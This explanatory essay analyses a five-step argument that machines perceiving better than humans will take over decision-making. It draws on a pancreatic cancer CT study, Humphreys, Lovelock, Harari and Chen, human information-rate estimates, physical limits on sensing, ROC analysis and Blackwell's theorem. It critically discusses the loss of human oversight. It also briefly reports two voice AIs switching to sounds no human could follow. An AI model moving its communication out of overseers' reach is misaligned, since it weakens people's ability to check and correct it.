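# Would machines that perceive the world better than humans take over human decision-making?

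## The argument and the steps it depends on

People increasingly rely on machines to gather and interpret information for them, from medical scans to traffic reports. One argument about artificial intelligence (AI) starts from this reliance. If machines come to perceive the world better than people do, they will also make better decisions. Decisions will then pass to them, and once enough have passed, people will no longer control the outcome. Parts of the argument come from the philosophy of science, environmental thought, popular history and engineering, and the writers disagree about whether this outcome would be a danger, a natural succession or an improvement.

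### One scan, two readers

A machine's advantage in perception could matter a great deal for pancreatic cancer, because more than 85% of patients learn that they have the disease only after it has spread, according to Mayo Clinic. Researchers there built REDMOD, a program that searches for early signs of the cancer in ordinary CT scans (cross-sectional X-ray images). According to BMJ Group, which published the study in its journal *Gut* in April 2026, the researchers compared scans from 219 patients whom radiologists had cleared, but who were diagnosed with the cancer between three months and about three years later, with scans from 1,243 people who had not developed it up to three years on.

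The program traces the outline of the pancreas and measures the texture of the tissue. Its developers began with 968 measurements per scan and kept 40, which the program combines into a risk score. The ASCO Post's *AI Model Enables Earlier Detection of Pancreatic Cancer on Routine CT Scans* reports that, on test scans not used in its training, the program flagged 73.0% of the hidden cancers, at a median of 475 days before diagnosis. Radiologists caught 38.9%. On scans taken more than two years before diagnosis, the program caught 68% and radiologists 23%, though that comparison rests on few cases.

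In a clinic, a patient with new diabetes might have a scan on which the radiologist sees a normal pancreas but the program returns a high score. Somebody then has to choose between sending the patient home and ordering an endoscopic ultrasound, in which a doctor passes a probe down the throat and takes a sample of tissue. The radiologist can't see anything on the scan that would confirm or rule out the flag. The flag may well be wrong, since *AI model flags pancreatic cancer on CT*, in GI & Hepatology News, gives a false-positive rate of about 19%. If, for illustration, 10 in every 1,000 patients had a hidden tumour, the program's error rates would produce about 7 correct flags and nearly 190 false ones.

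Ajit Goenka, the study's senior author, thinks the flag should inform the next step "without dictating it". Goenka also concedes that nobody has yet defined a procedure for settling flagged cases, like the one breast screening has for borderline findings. The researchers have so far tested the program only on past scans, and a trial with new patients is to follow.

### Perception, decision and authority

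Perception means getting information about the state of the world by sensing signals and interpreting them. Processing is everything that happens to a signal between the sensing and the decision. In the clinic, the scanner does the sensing. A radiologist's eyes and brain then process the scan in one way, and REDMOD, a program that calculates textures, processes it in a very different way. Both start from the same scan, so REDMOD's advantage lies in processing. A decision is a choice among the available actions, and it depends on what the chooser has perceived and what the chooser wants.

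*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Shareholders have rights over a company's board, but the board may follow the top executives, who in turn often approve whatever the divisions propose. This gap arises because the person with the right to decide may lack information. A boss can always overrule a subordinate, but a boss who knows little about the options, and whose aims are close enough to the subordinate's, does best to approve the proposal because choosing something else could turn out worse. A boss with too much to supervise is in a similar position, with no time to learn about each case.

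The radiologist who signs the report has formal authority over it. But if she orders an ultrasound whenever the program flags a scan, and never otherwise, the program's output determines what happens to the patient. Real authority has then moved from her to the program, even though no rule has changed.

Human oversight is people's ability to check, correct or stop a machine's decisions. The right to do so does not guarantee the ability. A hospital can require a doctor to approve every flag a machine raises, but how much oversight that provides depends on whether the doctor has anything to check the flag against.

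### The five steps

Extended from one clinic to a whole society, the argument runs:

1. Human perception and processing have limits that machines need not share.
2. Machines will therefore come to perceive better in most domains that matter.
3. Whoever perceives better decides better.
4. Decisions pass to whoever decides better.
5. Once most decisions have passed, humans no longer control the outcome, and oversight cannot restore that control.

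The first four steps are premises and the fifth is the conclusion. The premises establish at most that machines make most decisions. The conclusion adds that people could not check those decisions or take them back, and this claim needs separate support.

The steps are also different kinds of claim, so evidence that would settle one may be irrelevant to another. Step 1 is a factual claim about nerves and senses and about what physics and engineering permit. Step 2 is a forecast that also involves a value judgment, because someone has to choose which domains are the ones "that matter". A forecaster who counts reading scans and steering vehicles may reach a different answer from one who counts raising children.

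Step 3 is a general claim of fact once the aims are fixed. For example, if we know what a patient wants, we can ask whether better information leads to choices that serve those wants. Deciding whose aims set the standard is a value judgment.

Step 4 is a forecast of how people and institutions will behave. It is easily confused with the claim that decisions *should* pass to whoever decides better, which is a value judgment. Neither claim implies the other. A hospital might have software read its scans because software is cheap, whether or not it should. It might also keep doctors reading them for fear of lawsuits, even if patients did worse.

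Step 5 combines a forecast about who will be in control with a factual claim about what overseers can do. Whether losing control would be bad is a separate judgment, and some people who expect the loss don't regret it.

### Who has argued for which steps

*The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2008), by the philosopher Paul Humphreys, is the most careful starting point for the argument, though its subject is narrower: the use of computer simulation in science. Humphreys was responding to the philosophers Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss, who had claimed that simulations raise few if any new philosophical problems. He replied that theories of knowledge, from Locke and Kant to Kuhn, had nearly always treated humans as the knowers, and that computational science pushes humans away from the centre. He wrote that a growing number of fields now have "superior, non-human, epistemic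 authorities". An epistemic authority is, roughly, a source whose results one has good reason to accept over one's own judgment.

The resulting problem is how humans can understand and evaluate scientific methods that transcend their own abilities. Humphreys calls this the anthropocentric predicament. Philosophers had long worried about knowing the world from a merely human standpoint, but the theories and concepts involved at least suited human minds, whereas scientists build simulations partly to suit computers. Chemists, for instance, cannot calculate the energy levels of any but the smallest molecules directly from quantum theory, so they choose approximations that a computer can carry out. Humphreys sets aside fully automated science and discusses only a hybrid scenario, in which machines do part of the science and people still have to use the results. Even in that scenario, no person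 can examine and justify every element of the computation, a condition Humphreys calls epistemic opacity.

This supports step 1 and, for parts of science, makes step 2 a claim about the present rather than a forecast. But the essay is about scientific method, and Humphreys does not ask who should act on the results. An authority on what is true is not automatically an authority on what to do, so anyone who argues from one to the other has to add steps 3 and 4.

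In *Novacene* (2019), James Lovelock, the British scientist behind the Gaia hypothesis (that living things and their surroundings together keep the Earth habitable), predicts an age of electronic beings, or "cyborgs", descended from today's AI. He gives his central argument in *James Lovelock*, a BBC Science Focus interview about the book. He says signals travel about 10,000 times faster along copper wire than along neurons, so beings without neurons will think and act roughly 10,000 times faster than people. By his estimate, people are faster than plants by about the same factor.

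*Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs* (Nautilus, 2020), an extract from the book, extends the comparison to the senses. Early single cells needed about a second to respond to a change in light, and Lovelock supposes that a cyborg could detect one in a femtosecond, a millionth of a billionth of a second. He grants that organic senses already work close to the limits of what is possible, and that human sight is only slightly too weak to detect single quanta of light. He still thinks people will be no more in charge of cyborgs than a pet is of its owner, but he expects no war, because both sides will need to keep the planet cool.

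Lovelock gives reasons for steps 1 and 2, then concludes in step 5 that humans would lose control. In the extract, he doesn't explain why faster perception would lead to better decisions or how machines would take over those decisions, and relies instead on the comparisons with plants and a pet. Even the inference from fast signals to fast thought is more assertion than argument. Powell's *Cyborgs will replace humans and reshape the world, famed scientist says* quotes the astrobiologist David Grinspoon, who objected that such predictions rest on untested answers to questions about brains and consciousness.

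The historian Yuval Noah Harari explains how decisions might pass from humans to machines through a short history of authority. In *Homo Deus*, a talk presenting his 2016 book of the same name, Harari (2017) says that authority in medieval Europe came from God, through scripture and priests. Humanism moved it to human feelings, so the voter chose the ruler and the customer was always right. A newer outlook, which Harari calls dataism, moves it to data and the algorithms that process them.

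In this argument, people come to trust algorithms through ordinary experience. A driver trusts instinct over Google Maps, gets stuck in traffic, and follows the app the next time. The algorithm only has to make better decisions than the average human, which Harari thinks is a low bar given how people choose what to study and whom to marry. Sensors would increase the algorithm's advantage. One person judges another's mood from face, voice and posture, while an algorithm with a biometric sensor could also use blood pressure and brain activity.

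That gives step 4 a mechanism, and it gives step 2 a version in which machines perceive humans themselves. Harari mostly takes step 3 for granted, moving quickly from an algorithm that knows a person well to one that chooses well for that person. The traffic example helps only where everyone agrees on the destination. Harari is tentative about step 5. He thinks humans will very likely stay in control in the short term, but algorithms may later become too sophisticated for anyone to understand, and even the small elite at the top would then lose authority. He presents all this as possibilities, "not forecasts", and points out that North and South Korea used the same electricity very differently.

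In *Machine Ruling*, Zhe Chen (2015), of Northeastern University in China, recommends outright that machines take over human decision-making. Chen argues that human leaders forget, know only a fraction of what bears on a decision, and suffer from greed, fear and short-sightedness. In Chen's view, machines can draw on far more information and pass their memories on intact. They can also direct any number of people at once, where a human manager can supervise a few dozen at most, so the layers of middle management could be removed.

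The proposed system works in a loop. Sensors and phones send data to a cloud, where some programs make policy, others carry it out, and each person or object involved has its own scheduling program. People write the first generation of these programs and set the initial ethics and goals. After that, the system creates, adjusts and deletes its own programs, and a software module checks them and can stop any that depart from the goals.

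Chen argues for step 1, gives brief reasons for step 3, and defends the "should" version of step 4. For step 2, Chen relies mostly on confidence that the technology will be developed, and expects the first applications within five to twenty years of 2015. Chen is not worried about step 5, because he holds that machines cannot think as people do and remain tools. Yet Chen's list of functions for these tools includes determining objectives and ethics, and tools do not usually set their users' objectives.

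None of the four writers defends every step. Step 3 gets a few sentences from Chen and little from anyone else, and the claim that oversight cannot restore control gets hardly any defence. (A related argument from human inferiority, which the research group AI Impacts has set out, concerns control over society as a whole.)

### Three meanings of "transcendence"

Part of the argument's appeal comes from the idea that machines "transcend" human abilities. "Transcend" can mean three different things: that a machine does a task better than people, senses what they cannot sense, or knows what they cannot understand.

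In machine learning, "transcendence" means doing better on a task. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, use the word for a generative model that outperforms the experts who produced its training data, which is surprising in a program that learns only to imitate. They trained a model on transcripts of chess games and found that it could sometimes play better than every player in the transcripts. They proved that low-temperature sampling, in which the model nearly always picks the move it rates most probable, can produce this effect because the scattered mistakes of individual players tend to drop out. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call this kind of gain skill denoising and add two others, skill selection and skill generalization. None of these gains requires better senses, and the chess model learned only from records of the players'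 own moves.

A machine can also do better than people by catching what they could have seen but missed. Russo's *AI catches aneurysms hiding in brain scans* describes a test on 3,856 scans at the American hospital network Northwell Health, where software found 84.6% of aneurysms (bulges in the wall of an artery) and radiologists found 71.8%. Specialists then reviewed the disputed images and confirmed 55 aneurysms that the original reports had left out, so these were visible to a trained eye. The software missed 30 that the radiologists had found.

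Machines that sense what humans cannot, such as radio telescopes and CT scanners, are older and more familiar. *Extending Ourselves*, Thagard's review of an earlier book by Humphreys, summarises the book's view that instruments detect properties and that people often have good grounds for trusting them about things nobody can observe directly. REDMOD comes close to sensing what humans cannot, because the cancers it targets show no distinct mass even when experts go back to the scan. But radiologists did flag 38.9% of them, so there is no sharp limit to what humans can see. An instrument with superhuman senses also need not be mysterious, since anyone can learn how a Geiger counter works.

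The claim that machines would know things humans cannot understand is the strongest of the three and the hardest to define. Harari's example is a bank that refuses a loan and cannot explain why, because its algorithm relies on patterns that nobody at the bank can recognise. The bank follows the algorithm because it tends to be right. Humphreys's concern is that nobody can follow the whole computation, but people can still understand the answer, as they do when a calculator multiplies two long numbers. Lovelock means something more extreme, a world as far beyond human comprehension as the human world is beyond a dog's.

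Evidence for one of these claims may therefore have no bearing on the others. Superhuman senses support steps 1 and 2. Better performance on a task is closer to step 3, since many tasks end in a choice. Knowledge that people cannot understand bears most directly on oversight, in step 5. Beating everyone it learned from does not make a chess program an example of such knowledge, because anyone who knows the rules can check who won.

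## Human limits in sensing and processing, and which of them machines escape

Human eyes respond to light with wavelengths between roughly 400 and 700 nanometres (billionths of a metre), a small part of a spectrum that runs from radio waves many metres long to gamma rays shorter than an atom is wide. Human ears pick up sounds of about 20 to 20,000 vibrations a second, and many bats hunt by echoes too high for people to hear. Instruments already cover most of the ranges that people miss, so step 1 is easy to accept for sensing. Processing is harder to compare, because brains and computers treat signals differently. Some neuroscientists have tried to quantify human processing by measuring how much information goes into a person and how much comes out.

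### From the eye to the keyboard

Information is usually measured in bits. One bit is what you learn from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (*Neuron*, 2024), Zheng and Meister estimated that the human senses gather about a billion bits per second, while behaviour uses only about 10.

The larger number comes from the cones, the cells in the eye that handle nearly all everyday vision. A cone's voltage varies over a range of about 100 millivolts. It also fluctuates by about 1 millivolt when the light stays the same, so the cell can signal roughly 100 distinguishable levels. The signal can change about 20 times a second. A standard formula for the capacity of a noisy channel then gives, for each cone,

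20 × log₂(100²) ≈ 270 bits per second.

The roughly 6 million cones in one eye can produce at most 1.6 billion bits per second, and only if the light varies in the most informative way possible. The million fibres of the optic nerve carry much less to the brain, at most about 100 million bits per second by Zheng and Meister's estimate. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, cite an estimate ten times lower, which other researchers scaled up from recordings of guinea pig eyes.

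Typing shows where the smaller number comes from. An advanced typist copying a manuscript produces 120 words a minute, or 2 a second. At 5 characters to a word, that makes 10 keystrokes a second. If all 26 letters were equally likely at every point, each keystroke would carry log₂ 26, or about 4.7 bits. But English is predictable, and after "th" an "e" is much more likely than a "k". Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, found in 1951 that a character of English text carries only about 1 bit. So the typist's rate is

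2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s.

Typists rely on this predictability, and they slow down sharply when they have to type random characters.

The calculation covers only differences that matter to the task. The rate is I = H(A) − H(A|C), where H(A) is an observer's uncertainty about the person's next action and H(A|C) is the uncertainty that remains once the observer knows the whole context, including the manuscript. For a typist who makes no mistakes, the second term is zero. Nothing that leaves the text unchanged adds to the rate, whether it is a keystroke that lasts 92 milliseconds instead of 91, a yawn, or something the typist notices or thinks. Zheng and Meister leave out activities such as dancing and dreaming because they have no correct result to score.

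In The Transmitter's interview with both researchers, *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, Meister argues that slow fingers don't explain the typist's limit, because people also take in information at about 10 bits per second when they don't have to move. His evidence includes contests in which players study a scrambled Rubik's cube, put on a blindfold and then solve it. One record holder needed about 5.5 seconds to take in one of roughly 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, a rate of 11.8 bits per second. A memory champion who learned the order of a shuffled deck of cards in under 13 seconds reached about 18 bits per second.

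Other tasks give rates from about 5 to 50 bits per second, so "ten bits per second" is only a rough figure. People who press a key to match a flashing light manage about 5, and *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* found about 5 to 6 for pointing with a computer mouse. Estimates for reading and for recognising objects run from about 30 to 50. Even the lowest estimate for the optic nerve is hundreds of thousands of times the highest of these rates.

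Nobody has explained the gap. Part of it arises because the senses work on many things at once, while deliberate thought handles one at a time. A guest at a noisy party follows a single conversation, and chess grandmasters examine candidate moves one after another. A shortage of neurons seems an unlikely cause, since a simulated circuit of only 2,000 neurons can reproduce much of how monkeys make simple perceptual decisions. Computers aren't restricted to one task at a time. A hospital can process a hundred scans at once by running a hundred copies of a program.

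### Does the figure leave out most of what the brain does?

The neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski published an objection in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2025. As Xie and Alanwar summarise it, the limit appears to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which engages most of the neurons in the central nervous system and carries most of a person's information. *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (Case Western Reserve University, 2025) reports that he called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but noted that the total could be much higher if it included processes such as walking.

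How much higher depends on what one counts. Suppose a walker has 10 groups of joints and each group takes one of 10 positions 10 times a second. If every position were equally likely and the groups moved independently, posture alone would carry about 330 bits per second. But a walker's joints move together in regular patterns, so this figure is too high, just as 4.7 bits per keystroke is too high for English text, where letters also follow patterns.

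Jiang (2026) in effect replies to this in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*. When someone turns one face of a Rubik's cube, the fingers shift, the grip tightens and the sense of touch corrects the movement. These adjustments all serve a single choice, to make that turn, and Zheng and Meister's measure counts only the choice. The spinal cord, the muscles and the cube's own mechanism determine the details of the movement. As *Internal Mechanisms of Human Motor Behaviour* describes, the physiologist Nikolai Bernstein had made a similar distinction between a level of control that needs attention and determines what a person does, and a background level that works without attention and determines how they do it.

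This reply works well for the cube but less well for someone who trips on a kerb. A person who recovers has responded to new information without first making a deliberate choice, and the response matters a great deal. Zheng and Meister discuss unconscious processing, but mainly the idea that people absorb large amounts of visual detail this way. They cite experiments in which kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes. The kittens' brains adapted, but what they learned about the angles of lines amounts to only about two bits. This evidence has little bearing on movement, so Sauerbrei and Pruszynski's point stands.

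For step 1, the dispute means that the 10-bit figure applies to only some decisions. The bottleneck limits deliberate decisions, such as diagnosing a patient or setting a budget, but much of the skill in riding a bicycle or operating on a patient bypasses it. *Diversity-enabled sweet spots in layered architectures and speed-accuracy trade-offs in sensorimotor control* (2019) uses the example of a mountain biker on a twisting, bumpy trail. Nerves force a severe trade-off between speed and accuracy, yet most riders stay on the trail. This may be because the brain divides the work between layers of control, which lets a system with slow parts perform well.

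Brain implants may not free people from these limits. Elon Musk has said that his company Neuralink aims to build a high-bandwidth link between brains and AI because fingers are too slow. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate through such a link at about 10 bits per second, so a telephone would work just as well. Jiang is more cautious, since implants can bypass damaged nerves and reduce errors, and it is still unknown whether the brain contains a faster stream of plans than behaviour reveals. But Jiang expects the larger gains to be held back because a person would still have to form and confirm each intention.

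### Time, computation and communication

Human processing is limited in more than speed. In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020), the cognitive scientist Thomas Griffiths argues that human intelligence gets its character from limits on time, computation and communication, none of which a machine has to share.

People have well under a million hours in which to learn from experience. Often they must learn much faster than that, because anyone who needed thousands of examples to recognise a tiger would not have survived. Developers can train a machine on more data than a person could take in over a lifetime. Griffiths calculated that someone would have to talk without pause for more than 5,000 years to produce the text used to train GPT-3, a language model from 2020. According to Xie and Alanwar, a person has taken in between 30 million and 400 million words by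 the age of 20, at least a thousand times fewer than a large language model is trained on.

Counting pictures as well as words changes the comparison. Xie and Alanwar also cite the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who calculated that a four-year-old has received about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes, fifty times the text in the largest training sets. Zheng and Meister estimate that a person could retain less than 4 billion bytes from a hundred years of sleepless study. Their figure is much smaller because it covers only what someone could take in and remember, while LeCun's covers everything that reaches the eyes. Whether people or machines have more data therefore depends on how much a child learns from visual input it doesn't remember, which neither calculation measures.

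A machine also escapes this limit only where somebody has collected the data. If a hospital has seen only five cases of a rare tumour, more computing power won't supply more cases. Griffiths names particle physics and cosmology as fields where data are scarce. When data are scarce, a learner needs inductive biases, meaning anything other than the data that steers it towards one conclusion over another, and evolution has given people many useful ones.

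Human computation is limited to one brain of fixed capacity, so people break problems into subgoals. The fastest human solvers of the Rubik's cube use about 50 moves and work in stages, such as finishing one side first. A short booklet can hold the whole method. Computers have found a solution of 20 moves or fewer from every starting position, but those solutions have so little pattern that they fill a gigantic lookup table. When a problem is too large for one machine, engineers can add processors. This works best when the problem splits into parts that can run at the same time, because a step that depends on an earlier result can't start until that result is ready.

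The last of Griffiths's limits is that people can't copy the contents of one brain into another. They rely instead on teaching, speech, writing and institutions, which convey information slowly. Speech, for example, carries about 39 bits per second across 17 languages. Engineers can copy what one system has learned directly into another, and can combine what many systems have learned in parallel. Griffiths remarks that the destruction of such a system might not be a bad outcome if it had already passed on its data. Machines can also communicate with each other without human language. Xie and Alanwar describe a demonstration from early 2025 in which two voice programs began talking in English, established that both were AIs, and switched to modem-like sounds that no human listener could follow.

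This may be the most important of the three differences for the argument. Most of a radiologist's experience is lost when she retires, whereas a thousand hospitals could run the same program. But copying also spreads errors. If the program misses a tumour on a scan, every identical copy given that scan will miss it too, though at least one of a thousand radiologists would probably find it.

Griffiths concludes that machines will have a different kind of intelligence from humans because they face different problems. This is a weaker claim than saying machines will be better at everything, and people may keep an advantage wherever they must learn quickly from few examples.

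### Limits that no machine escapes

Zheng and Meister go further than Griffiths. They write that machines will clearly excel at every task people now perform, simply because computing power doubles every two years. But more computing power can't remove the limits on perception that come from physics.

Sensor noise limits both human eyes and machines. Light arrives as separate photons at random moments, so a sensor that receives N photons on average in a given time will typically be off by about √N. With 100 photons the error is about 10%, and with 10,000 it is about 1%, so halving the error takes four times as much light. The same rule applies to X-rays in CT scanners, where a clearer image requires exposing the patient to more radiation. Limiting the dose leaves some noise in the scans, and REDMOD, the program that searches for early pancreatic cancer, has to work with it.

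Diffraction limits fine detail. Light spreads out as it passes through an opening, so two points that are too close together blur into one. The smallest angle an instrument can resolve is about 1.22 λ/D, where λ is the wavelength and D is the width of the opening. For green light and a pupil 3 millimetres wide, two dots 10 metres away merge when they are about 2 millimetres apart. Engineers can build much wider openings, but the same limit applies. A satellite 500 kilometres up with a mirror 2.4 metres across can't separate details less than about 14 centimetres apart, which is too coarse to read a number plate.

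Signals also take time to travel. The fastest human nerves carry them at roughly 100 metres a second. Light in a glass fibre goes about two million times faster, but a message from London to New York and back still needs at least 55 milliseconds. Delays grow with size in both brains and machines. Jiang cites a proposal that large brains keep their timing with a few thick, fast fibres between distant regions. Such fibres take up space and use energy, which is presumably why brains don't use them everywhere.

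Energy also limits processing. By the physicist Rolf Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat at body temperature. *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain* puts the brain's theoretical minimum at 2.37 watts and its actual use for computing and communication at about 3 watts, which would make it 79% efficient, while computers use about a billion times their minimum. The brain's minimum is doubtful, because it implies that the brain erases nearly 10²¹ bits a second, whereas *Artificial Stupidity* cites an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom of at most 10¹⁷ operations a second. If each operation erased one bit, the minimum would be less than a thousandth of a watt. Today's chips are wasteful by any of these standards, but their owners can compensate by using more electricity. A whole brain runs on about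 20 watts, and a large data centre draws millions of times as much.

Finally, some events leave no trace. No instrument can recover a conversation that nobody recorded and everyone present has forgotten. A scan taken before a tumour has changed the surrounding tissue contains no sign of it for a radiologist or a program to find. REDMOD missed 27% of the hidden cancers in its test. Some of those may have been impossible to detect, though the test can't show how many.

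### What would thinking 10,000 times faster gain?

We can use these limits to judge the claim in Lovelock's *Novacene* that electronic beings will think and act about 10,000 times faster than people. His most extreme example, a cyborg that detects a change in light within a femtosecond, conflicts with the physics of light. One cycle of green light lasts nearly two femtoseconds. In a well-lit room, a sensor one centimetre square receives on average less than one photon per femtosecond, so it couldn't tell in that time whether somebody had dimmed the lamp.

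A being that thought 10,000 times faster than a human would spend much of its time waiting. A message takes 55 milliseconds to cross the Atlantic and return, which would seem to it like more than nine minutes. If its parts were on opposite sides of the Atlantic, any thought that required one part to get a reply from the other would take at least that long.

A machine that thinks faster than people would still have to wait for physical events. A car at 100 kilometres an hour covers about 28 metres while its driver takes a second to react, and then roughly another 50 metres while braking. A machine that reacted in a tenth of a second would save 25 metres. One that reacted in a ten-thousandth of a second would save less than 3 metres more, and the braking distance would stay the same because it depends on the tyres and the road. The same limit applies to medical research. Suppose that doctors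 spend six months planning and analysing a trial and two years following the patients. Thinking 10,000 times faster would cut the six months to under half an hour, but the patients would take just as long to recover or relapse, so the project would shrink only from 30 months to 24.

The gain would be much larger for problems that need no new observations, such as finding a proof or planning a chess game. On such problems, one day of machine time would be worth 27 years of human thought. A fast machine could also attend to thousands of slow situations in the time a person needs for one. For example, faster reading would let a hospital recheck every scan in its archive, though it wouldn't make a tumour visible any earlier.

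Speed matters most when something else in the surroundings is fast. Zheng and Meister suggest that people get by on 10 bits per second because their ancestors settled in surroundings that change slowly enough, and that even this rate is needed only in emergencies. A snail is slower still, and its pace is adequate until it has to cross a highway. In tournaments of StarCraft, a fast-moving strategy game, organisers let programs play against people only if the programs slow down to a human rate of action. Outside such games nobody is obliged to impose such a limit, and a company whose rivals trade or negotiate at machine speed may find that its old pace is no longer adequate. Lovelock's comparison with plants leaves out that how much a person loses by being slow depends partly on how many fast machines other people already use.

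## What it means to perceive better

Besides being faster, a machine might perceive better than a person by detecting a wider range of signals, drawing finer distinctions, covering more places or making fewer errors. In ordinary instruments these advantages often don't come together, though Step 2 uses the word "better" as if they did. A thermal camera detects heat that people can't see, but it usually can't read a printed sign because the ink and the paper are equally warm. A kitchen scale can display weights to a hundredth of a gram and still be five grams off. Some rapid tests for a virus give a result in fifteen minutes but miss infections that a slower laboratory test would find. Cameras can cover every junction in a city, but a police officer standing at one junction may be better at telling whether a driver is drunk.

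Range, detail, speed and coverage matter to a decision-maker mainly because they can prevent errors. But there is more than one kind of error, so even "fewer errors" is ambiguous.

### Sensitivity, specificity and the ROC curve

An observer judging whether a patient has a disease can miss a real case or raise a false alarm. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the observer flags, and specificity is the share of healthy people that the observer does not flag. REDMOD, the pancreatic cancer program, has a sensitivity of 73% and a specificity of about 81% (100% minus its false-positive rate).

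Each figure means little without the other, since a program that flagged every scan would have a sensitivity of 100%. Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, combines the two but can also mislead, because an observer who always answers "healthy" is 99% accurate if one patient in a hundred is ill.

Observers can also differ in which error they make more often. *External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception* compared a program with three radiologists on X-rays of children, some of whom had intussusception, in which one stretch of bowel slides into the next. The program detected 81.7% of the real cases and the radiologists 49.7%. The program also correctly ruled out the condition in 81.7% of the children without it. Two of the radiologists did better on that measure, with 87.2% and 89%, but those differences could be due to chance.

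Many programs give a score rather than a yes or no, so somebody has to choose the cut-off above which a case is flagged. Lowering the cut-off catches more real cases but also raises more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting sensitivity against the false-positive rate at every possible cut-off. Guessing produces a diagonal line from the bottom left to the top right, and a perfect observer's curve passes through the top left corner.

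Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) explain in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that the area under the curve equals the probability that a randomly chosen person with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. The area is therefore 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect observer. It measures how well the scores rank people, but it leaves out much of what a decision depends on. Their example is ADNEX, a program that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. In a test on 894 women, its area was 0.91. If someone divided all its estimates by 100, the ranking and the area would stay the same, but no estimate would exceed 1%. Surgeons who used the commonly recommended cut-off of 10% would treat every tumour as benign.

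That cut-off reflects a judgment about how many unnecessary operations are acceptable for each necessary one. Performing advanced surgery whenever the chance of cancer is at least 10% means accepting up to nine. Clinicians from different countries suggested cut-offs from 5%, which allows nineteen, to 40%, which allows three unnecessary operations for every two necessary ones. The area under the curve doesn't depend on the cut-off, so it can't show which observer is better for a clinician who has chosen one.

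The problem is most obvious when two ROC curves cross. *Four overlooked errors in ROC analysis* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways of reading electrocardiograms that both have an area under the curve of 0.74. One does better if doctors can tolerate only a few false alarms, and the other if they can tolerate many.

An observer with a larger area under the ROC curve can be the worse choice. Suppose a machine flags 95% of real cases and 30% of healthy people, while a human flags 60% of real cases and 2% of healthy people. If both answer only yes or no, the areas are about 0.83 for the machine and 0.79 for the human. Among 1,000 patients, 100 of whom are ill, the machine misses 5 cases and wrongly flags 270 people, while the human misses 40 and wrongly flags 18. If a miss does five times as much harm as a false alarm, the machine's errors add up to 5 × 5 + 270 = 295 units of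 harm and the human's to 5 × 40 + 18 = 218, so the human is the better choice. If a miss does ten times as much harm, the totals are 320 for the machine and 418 for the human, so the machine is the better choice.

An average over many tasks can hide even larger differences. *Diagnostic Accuracy of a Multi-Target Artificial Intelligence Service* tested a program that looks for 16 kinds of finding on CT scans of the chest and abdomen. Its overall area under the ROC curve was 0.88, while the best of four radiologists reached 0.81. For urinary stones, however, the program scored about 0.52, barely better than chance.

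### When one signal is better for every decision

In the early 1950s the American statistician David Blackwell worked out when one source of information is at least as good as another for every decision. His answer uses the idea of a garbling, a noisier copy of a signal that adds no information to the original. If an assistant reads an instrument's display aloud and gets some digits wrong at random, the listener hears a garbling of the display.

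In symbols, let θ be the true state of the world, m the machine's reading and h the human's. If h is a garbling of m, then

P(h | θ) = Σₘ K(h | m) × P(m | θ),

where K(h | m) is the probability that noise turns the reading m into h. The important condition is that K doesn't depend on θ, so the noise contains no information about the world.

Blackwell's theorem, which *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets out in modern terms, states that the machine's signal is at least as good for every decision-maker exactly when the human's signal is a garbling of it, or has the same error rates as a garbling would. Let V(m) be the best average payoff that a person can get by using m alone, and V(h) the best from using h alone. Then

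V(m) ≥ V(h) for all aims and all prior beliefs ⇔ some K satisfies the equation above.

One direction is easy to prove. Anyone who has m can add the noise K to it and then do whatever they would have done with h, so having m can't leave them worse off. In the other direction, if no such K exists, h must be strictly better for at least one decision. The lecture notes *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) prove this geometrically. The patterns of action that m allows form a convex set (one with no dents), and without such a K, h allows some pattern outside that set. A flat surface can then separate that pattern from the set, and its direction gives payoffs for which h does better.

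For yes-or-no questions, ROC curves can be used to test whether one observer perceives better than another. Goela and Raginsky (2018), in *Channel Polarization through the Lens of Blackwell Measures*, show that one observer's signal is at least as good as another's for every decision exactly when its ROC curve never falls below the other's. As *Measuring Choice Difficulty* (2026) notes, the ranking then holds no matter how much worse one kind of error is than the other. In the 1,000-patient example, the machine's and human's curves cross, which is why the choice between them depended on the harm of a miss.

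Blackwell's test leaves many pairs of signals unranked, and counting bits doesn't show which signal in such a pair is more useful. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell order* (2017) points out that the amount of information is not all that matters. A camera that identifies which of eight equally likely birds is in the garden supplies three bits and a smoke alarm supplies at most one, but someone deciding whether to leave the house needs the alarm.

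If "perceives better" means passing Blackwell's test, step 3 of the argument is nearly a theorem, though it still requires that whoever has the better signal uses it as well as possible and pursues the same aims. If "perceives better" means only covering a larger area, collecting more bits or being more accurate, step 3 will be false for some decisions.

### What processing cannot recover

A garbling loses information, and so can any other processing of a signal. Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, state the general rule. Let y be the fact of interest, such as whether a patient has cancer, x the scan and z anything that a person or program produces from the scan alone. Then

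I(x; y) ≥ I(z; y),

where I, the mutual information, is the average number of bits that one thing provides about another. This is the data-processing inequality: processing can't add information about y that the sensor failed to record. The same holds for errors, since an ideal classifier that works from z will be wrong at least as often as one that works from x.

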